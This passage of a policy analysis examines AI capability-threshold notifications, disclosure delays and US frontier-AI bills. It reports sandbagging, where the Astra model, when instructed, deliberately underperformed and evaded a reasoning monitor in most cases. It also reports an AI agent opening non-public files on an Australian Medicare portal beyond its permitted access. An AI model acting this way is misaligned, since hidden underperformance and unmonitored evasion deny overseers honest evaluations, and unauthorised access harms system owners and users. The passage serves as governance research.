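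The system card also points to a case in which day 0 might never come, because a model has hidden its abilities in testing and the company has no doubts to report. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it hid abilities in its real evaluations. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model did try to hide them.

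OpenAI handled Astra's biological rating more like the company in the invented example. It treated the model as High for biological and chemical weapons as a precaution, after results on three of its four tests exceeded their warning levels. It published that finding on release day, 27 days after the cyber warning about the same model. The rating was probably not a surprise, because OpenAI had been preparing for models at that level since June 2025. Still, a health agency relying on OpenAI's August posts would have learned nothing about Astra's biological capabilities, even though the posts covered its hacking in detail.

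Governments also differed in what they could do with the warning. The US government was in the small group of testers with access to Astra's full cyber capabilities (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). OpenAI declined to name the other organisations in the group. It acknowledged that the limits would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). A government outside the group would have known that a dangerous new tool existed but could not have used it to find flaws in its own systems.

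### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is harder to place on the timeline. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. According to a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the project had about a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 40 more organisations joined later, and by June there were 150 in more than 15 countries. Anthropic released a safer version of the model that month.

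Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking ability, but no threshold in its policy explains that decision, and no provision required it to tell a government why. Anthropic had removed its promise to notify the US government in version 3.0 of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect five weeks later, on 2 April, with changes Anthropic described as "mostly clarificatory". The policy's changelog records no cyber threshold added in any later version.

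Version 2.2 would have fitted the case much better. It said Anthropic would consider tiered access or phased deployment for models with advanced cyber abilities, which is roughly what Project Glasswing did. The notice clause would have applied if Anthropic had decided that Mythos needed more than ASL-2 protection. The footnote on unreleased models explicitly covered "limited deployments", and Anthropic expected to share its test details with the US government in such cases. Anthropic had a model that seemed to fit both provisions within about two months of removing them.

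Some other obligations existed in April. Under California's law, giving a model to outside organisations for their own use counts as deployment, even if the public cannot have it. So if Mythos was above the compute threshold, Anthropic owed a public transparency report when the first partners started using it. It also owed California its regular summaries of internal risk, and if any of the partners were in the EU, it may have owed the AI Office a Model Report. These duties could have led Anthropic to disclose a good deal about the model, but none required it to tell the federal government that it considered the model too dangerous to release.

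The US government might have learned about Mythos through its voluntary testing agreements with developers, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since joined, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. But a company can submit a model for testing without explaining why it decided to hold the model back. Executive Order 14409 might have prompted a review of Mythos, but it was not issued until June.

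Indirect evidence suggests that Britain had access to Mythos. Digital Today reported that AISI published results on 30 April in which GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos. AISI could hardly have made that comparison without testing Mythos or receiving detailed results from someone who had. Either would mean that a foreign government body learned about the model's abilities within weeks of its limited release. The comparison doesn't show when AISI got access, on what terms, or whether Anthropic explained why it was holding the model back. The same questions are unanswered for the United States.

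The blog post also describes a small breach in which members of a Discord group reportedly reached Mythos by using a contractor's access and guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits. They used the model but did not obtain its weights, and nobody seems to have been harmed, so California's law would not have treated the breach as a critical safety incident. But it would have mattered a great deal to a government that strangers were using a model its developer considered too dangerous for the public.

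### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least 72 days after the agent opened the files and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

This was a failure of incident reporting, and a threshold notice would not have fixed it. The people running the portal needed to know which files the agent had opened, how it got in, whether it had copied anything, and whether the vulnerability was still there. A threshold notice would have included none of this, because it only describes what a model can do. The agent's model also may not have crossed any threshold, since even a fairly weak agent can open poorly protected files.

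The notice would probably also have gone to the wrong country. Anthropic's old clause covered only the US government, and the Seoul commitments mention only a company's home government. A US agency fully informed about the model in June would have had no reason to contact the Australian government about a portal it didn't know existed.

OpenAI's conduct that August shows that a company can promptly disclose a new model's abilities without promptly disclosing an incident. It told the public about Astra within about a day of its determination, when Astra had harmed nobody. The same month, it learned that one of its agents had been inside an Australian government system, but the news didn't reach that government until September.

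The American and European laws probably didn't require OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Under California's law, a model reading non-public files is a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, and even then the report would go to California. Under the EU's rules, reports go to European authorities. Australian law may have required more. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI treated the disclosure as a duty or a courtesy.

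A strict deadline would have shortened only the part of the delay after OpenAI found out. If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August. Under New York's 72-hour limit, Australia would have heard in August or the first days of September. But OpenAI took at least a month to discover what the agent had done, and no reporting deadline can start before the company knows. OpenAI also did not know about the Hugging Face attack until a week afterwards, Forlini reported. OpenAI could have warned Australia in June only if it had been watching the agent closely enough to notice its actions.

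## Should crossing a threshold trigger a duty to notify?

A legislature could turn Anthropic's abandoned promise into law and require every large developer to tell the government when a model crosses a capability threshold. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues suggested something close to this in *Responsible Scaling* (March 2024), seven months before Anthropic made the promise. They compared Anthropic's first policy, which provided for notification only in a global emergency, with UK guidance that asks developers to inform the authorities once a model crosses a risk threshold. They recommended that every company name a specific threshold for notification, well below a global emergency.

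Members of Congress wrote several bills on frontier AI in 2026, and Anthropic drafted one too. Some would give the federal government much more information than it gets now, but none appears to require notice when a model crosses a threshold.

### Why supporters want a duty

Supporters of a duty to notify want agencies to have time to prepare. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designed a reporting system for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Her system would have engineers report to the project's leaders and would not regulate companies, but her reasons for early reporting apply to companies too. A model can cause harm during training or internal use, its abilities can surprise the people who built it, and those abilities may improve in jumps.

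She also recommends an emergency channel like CRITIC, a system that US agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. According to a declassified report she cites, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. A developer with a worrying result on a Friday night would need to know in advance whom to contact and how.

A duty to notify could also let officials question a company's judgement, provided it covered models that the company considers safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever effective compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. The company would have to send the regular reports even if it thought its model was harmless.

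Another argument for a duty is that, when notice is voluntary, a company that gives a warning may attract bad publicity or an order to withdraw its model, while a rival with an equally dangerous model stays quiet. A duty would apply equally to both if they used the same thresholds. Anderson-Samways and colleagues propose that a government body such as NIST, or the industry's Frontier Model Forum, standardise how companies define thresholds.

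Theft is the main worry for models that never go on sale. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that it may be impossible to protect model weights from determined states without the government's help, which officials can give only if they know about the model.

### Reporting before the risk is unacceptable

The threshold for notification can be lower than the one at which a model becomes too dangerous to use. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a significant buffer between the abilities that engineers must report and those that would halt the project. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar structure in a Chinese framework, in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI drew "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A government could require developers to notify it when a model crosses a yellow line.

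Anderson-Samways and colleagues tried to put numbers on such levels. In other industries, the highest tolerated annual chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion. They very tentatively suggested setting ASL-4 in that range and ASL-3 a hundred times lower. If ASL-4 began at one in 10,000, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million, and a notice at ASL-3 would go out well before the risk reached ASL-4. They would measure the risk without counting safeguards, so a company could not avoid the notice by arguing that its protections work.

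Nobody can reliably measure whether a model adds a one-in-a-million yearly risk of catastrophe, so such figures would not work as a legal trigger. They could still help officials decide how cautious to be when setting test-score thresholds.

A buffer also gives officials time only if models' abilities grow gradually. Suppose a test of weapons-related skill is scored out of 100, with a notice due at 60 and a ban on release at 80. If models gain five points a month, officials have four months to prepare. If a new model scores 85 when the last one scored 55, it passes both limits at once and officials have no time to prepare.

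### Objections and replies

Capability thresholds may be too vague to enforce. A prosecutor might have to prove that a model gave novices "significant" help by a particular date, which is hard even for the developer to establish. Defining thresholds by comparison with existing risk doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic once suggested that a model would reach ASL-4 if, in some field, misuse with AI became as great a risk as misuse without it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected that studies disagree about the existing risk, so a company could pick the estimate that suited it.

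A law could tie the duty to notify to something the company does, such as holding a meeting, recording a decision or adding safeguards, because these actions leave dated documents. For example, if the duty began when staff first told management in writing that they could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, a court would not have to decide how dangerous the model was.

But a developer could then write fewer such documents. It might test late, keep asking for more evidence, or never quite reach a conclusion.

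Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by requiring certain tests at set times and a report whatever the result. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even President Biden's 2023 order didn't require companies to run specific evaluations. A law could also treat a model as over the threshold until the developer shows otherwise, as Anthropic's old policy did, so that an undecided developer would still have to notify. It could state that a notice is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the EU's code of practice does for reports of serious incidents. Companies would also have less reason to avoid reaching a conclusion if a notice didn't oblige them to pause.

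Notices could also leak, and a foreign intelligence service could use a file of them to identify which models are worth stealing. The best protection is to keep them short. A notice could name the model, the threshold and a person to call, and officials who needed the test results could read them at the company's offices. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let developers impose similar conditions on their auditors, including limits on copying and note-taking. Even a short notice reveals that a dangerous model exists, but OpenAI announced that about Astra within a day.

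A prompt notice is of little use if nobody competent reads it. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write several sets of regulations and would license outside verifiers and review developers' reports. The bill establishes this position in its list of definitions, and none of its nine sections is about the office's staff or budget. A post on the forum LessWrong criticizes this in its title, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

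The number of notices would probably be manageable, though. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most fifteen companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. If each sent four notices a year, the office would receive 60, or just over one a week. Responding would take more work, but agencies that already defend networks or watch for outbreaks would do much of it. Congress has also considered paying for more expertise. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, an earlier draft from the same sponsors, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

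Companies may fear how the government would respond to a notification, especially after it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without published criteria. De Mooy suggests limiting officials' discretion. Every review would end in one of a few set outcomes, from permission to proceed to restriction under a named legal power. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority.

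The FRONTIER Act contains some of these protections. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", but would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. The order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making new findings. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds.

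These protections could be slow to help a developer. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional one. A suspension as long as the one in June, which lasted nineteen days, could therefore end before any judge considered it. If the Secretary used both periods in full, a model could be unavailable for 135 days before the government had to make a new finding. Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's approval from the start, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That would protect developers better but might delay the response to a real emergency.

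Finally, if a law only enforced each company's own framework, companies would decide what triggers their own legal duty to notify. They could raise a threshold just before a model reached it, or define it so narrowly that no model would qualify. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum thresholds and letting companies add stricter ones. The regulator's thresholds would be slower to update, because an agency has to consult the public before it changes a rule, while a company can reword its policy quickly.

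### Choices in designing a notice

Lawmakers would have to decide whether "cannot rule out" counts as crossing a threshold. For Astra, including it made a difference of 25 days. But as models improve, developers may be unable to rule out a crossing for almost any new model, and notices could become routine. Asking companies to explain what had changed since their last notice would help officials spot the notices that matter.

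A short deadline gets the warning out early but leaves little time to write it. A law could require a few lines within 72 hours of the first written doubt and a full account a month later. In the invented example of a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon, the government would hear by day 3 and have the details by about day 33, both before the model's public release on day 120.

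Whoever receives a notification needs both technical staff and permission to tell others. In the CRITIC system, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, the NSA sent each message to all its intended recipients at once. A single AI office could likewise notify the health, cyber and intelligence agencies at once, so developers would not have to guess who needs to know. The law would also have to cover when the office may warn other countries.

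Confidentiality could be temporary or partial. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly statistics on the models it reviews before release, the length of those reviews and their outcomes. Similar statistics on threshold notices would show the public whether companies were sending any, without revealing which models the notices concerned.

The hardest choice is what the government may do after it receives a notice. One option is to give it no new powers, since a warning helps hospitals and network defenders even if nobody restricts the model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Stronger powers would let officials do more with a warning, but also give companies more reason to delay it.

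### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than the other federal bills to requiring notice when a model crosses a threshold. Like California's law, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that identifies the thresholds they use, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. But a developer that found one of its models had crossed a threshold would not have to report this at the time.

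The bill's definition of an incident is broader than California's. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. Stealing a model's weights would be enough, and so would losing control of a model. The author, who is not a lawyer, thinks a model that breaks out of its test environment would qualify. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred.

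Large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another schedule the department agreed to. As under the state laws, a company could argue that the risk of someone stealing a weapons-capable model does not come from internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a broader duty to report catastrophic risk from a developer's models, "including internal use". The bill creates a channel for these broader reports but requires only the internal-use summaries.

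The bill would give the federal government more information when a model is released. A developer that redacted its public report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. If a developer gave a model to selected partners under confidentiality rules for security reasons, it could delay publishing the report but would have to send it to the government by the time the partners got access. If the bill had been law in April, Anthropic would have had to send the government a report on Mythos, provided the model was above the compute threshold.

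The most useful early warnings might come from independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records, talk to staff and assess models used internally. It would report to the government at least every six months, and within seven days if new information or "emergent model capabilities" invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

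In the invented biological model example, if the verifier heard of the company's doubts on day 5 and decided on day 15 that its last favourable finding was out of date, the government would know by day 22. But if the verifier thought the safeguards were still adequate, it would not owe a special report, and officials might have to wait for the next regular one. Under the bill, safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could cross a weapons threshold and still meet that standard, particularly if it was also very good at medical research.

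The verifier would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it found that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending." On a broad reading, this includes a serious risk that already exists, even if no attack is near. A narrower reading would require an alert only when there were signs of an actual catastrophe. The broad reading would cover many more threshold crossings, and regulations could specify which one applies.

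The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold might gain abilities that only larger models have today, and the office could not extend the law to cover it.

### Anthropic's draft and the other proposals

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico first described on 16 October, would also rely on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

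The deadline would not start until the evaluator finished. If a developer had doubts about a model in January and the next assessment ended in April, a report in April could still be on time. The draft would also let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government could not block a model solely because it greatly accelerated AI research.

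According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* noted that the damage thresholds are high and that the draft comes from a company it would regulate. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would also require developers to test their models and be open about the findings. This requirement could reveal that a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't oblige the developer to tell the government promptly.

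| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | The bill sets the level of harm |
| Whether doubt is enough | For incidents, a reasonable belief is | No, an evaluator must find an imminent risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours for incidents; seven days or 72 hours for verifiers' urgent reports; every three months for internal use | 72 hours after an assessment |
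| Recipient | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask to take part | Commerce Department |
| Confidentiality | Verifiers' reports exempt from federal freedom-of-information law, but developers publish redacted copies | Developers must be open about test findings |
| What the government may do next | Suspend the model by order | Ask a federal judge to suspend it |
| Duty on developers to report a threshold crossing | None | None reported |

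The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was a much broader draft that also covered workforce development, cybersecurity and international standards. Its rules for frontier AI would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency rules, whistleblower protection and independent verification among the draft's other provisions, but no duty to notify the government when a model crosses a threshold. De Mooy writes that the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Congress would hear about incidents sooner, but it would not hear about a dangerous model that hadn't caused an incident.

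### The dispute over state laws

A weak federal law could leave governments knowing less than a strong law in a single state would. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It defines incident reporting to include "other events" that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm. A threshold crossing seems to fit that description, so the bill would probably prevent California or New York from requiring notice of one, even though the bill doesn't require that notice itself.

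The earlier draft raised the same problem. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its restrictions on state laws made it harmful overall. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A single set of rules would be easier for developers to follow, and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents a uniform national standard as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations".

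Trahan has since changed her position on this point. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state could then require developers to give notice when a model crosses a threshold, in addition to the federal requirements. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reported that the revisions would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. The reported changes would partly address the complaints about staffing and late intervention, but they do not include a threshold notice.

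### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The sponsors had split up the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and bills carrying most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, but the full text of the revised bill was still unpublished at the end of November.

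Bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. They may push for stronger safeguards, but Trump could veto any bill they pass. The News International reports that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

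Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would go much further. It would require AI companies to obtain renewable federal charters. Officials would test high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release, so they would not have to rely on companies to report dangerous abilities. Inspectors could also order emergency shutdowns.

States may act sooner. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Like the federal bills, it would require a report after an incident, not when a company finds that its model could cause one.
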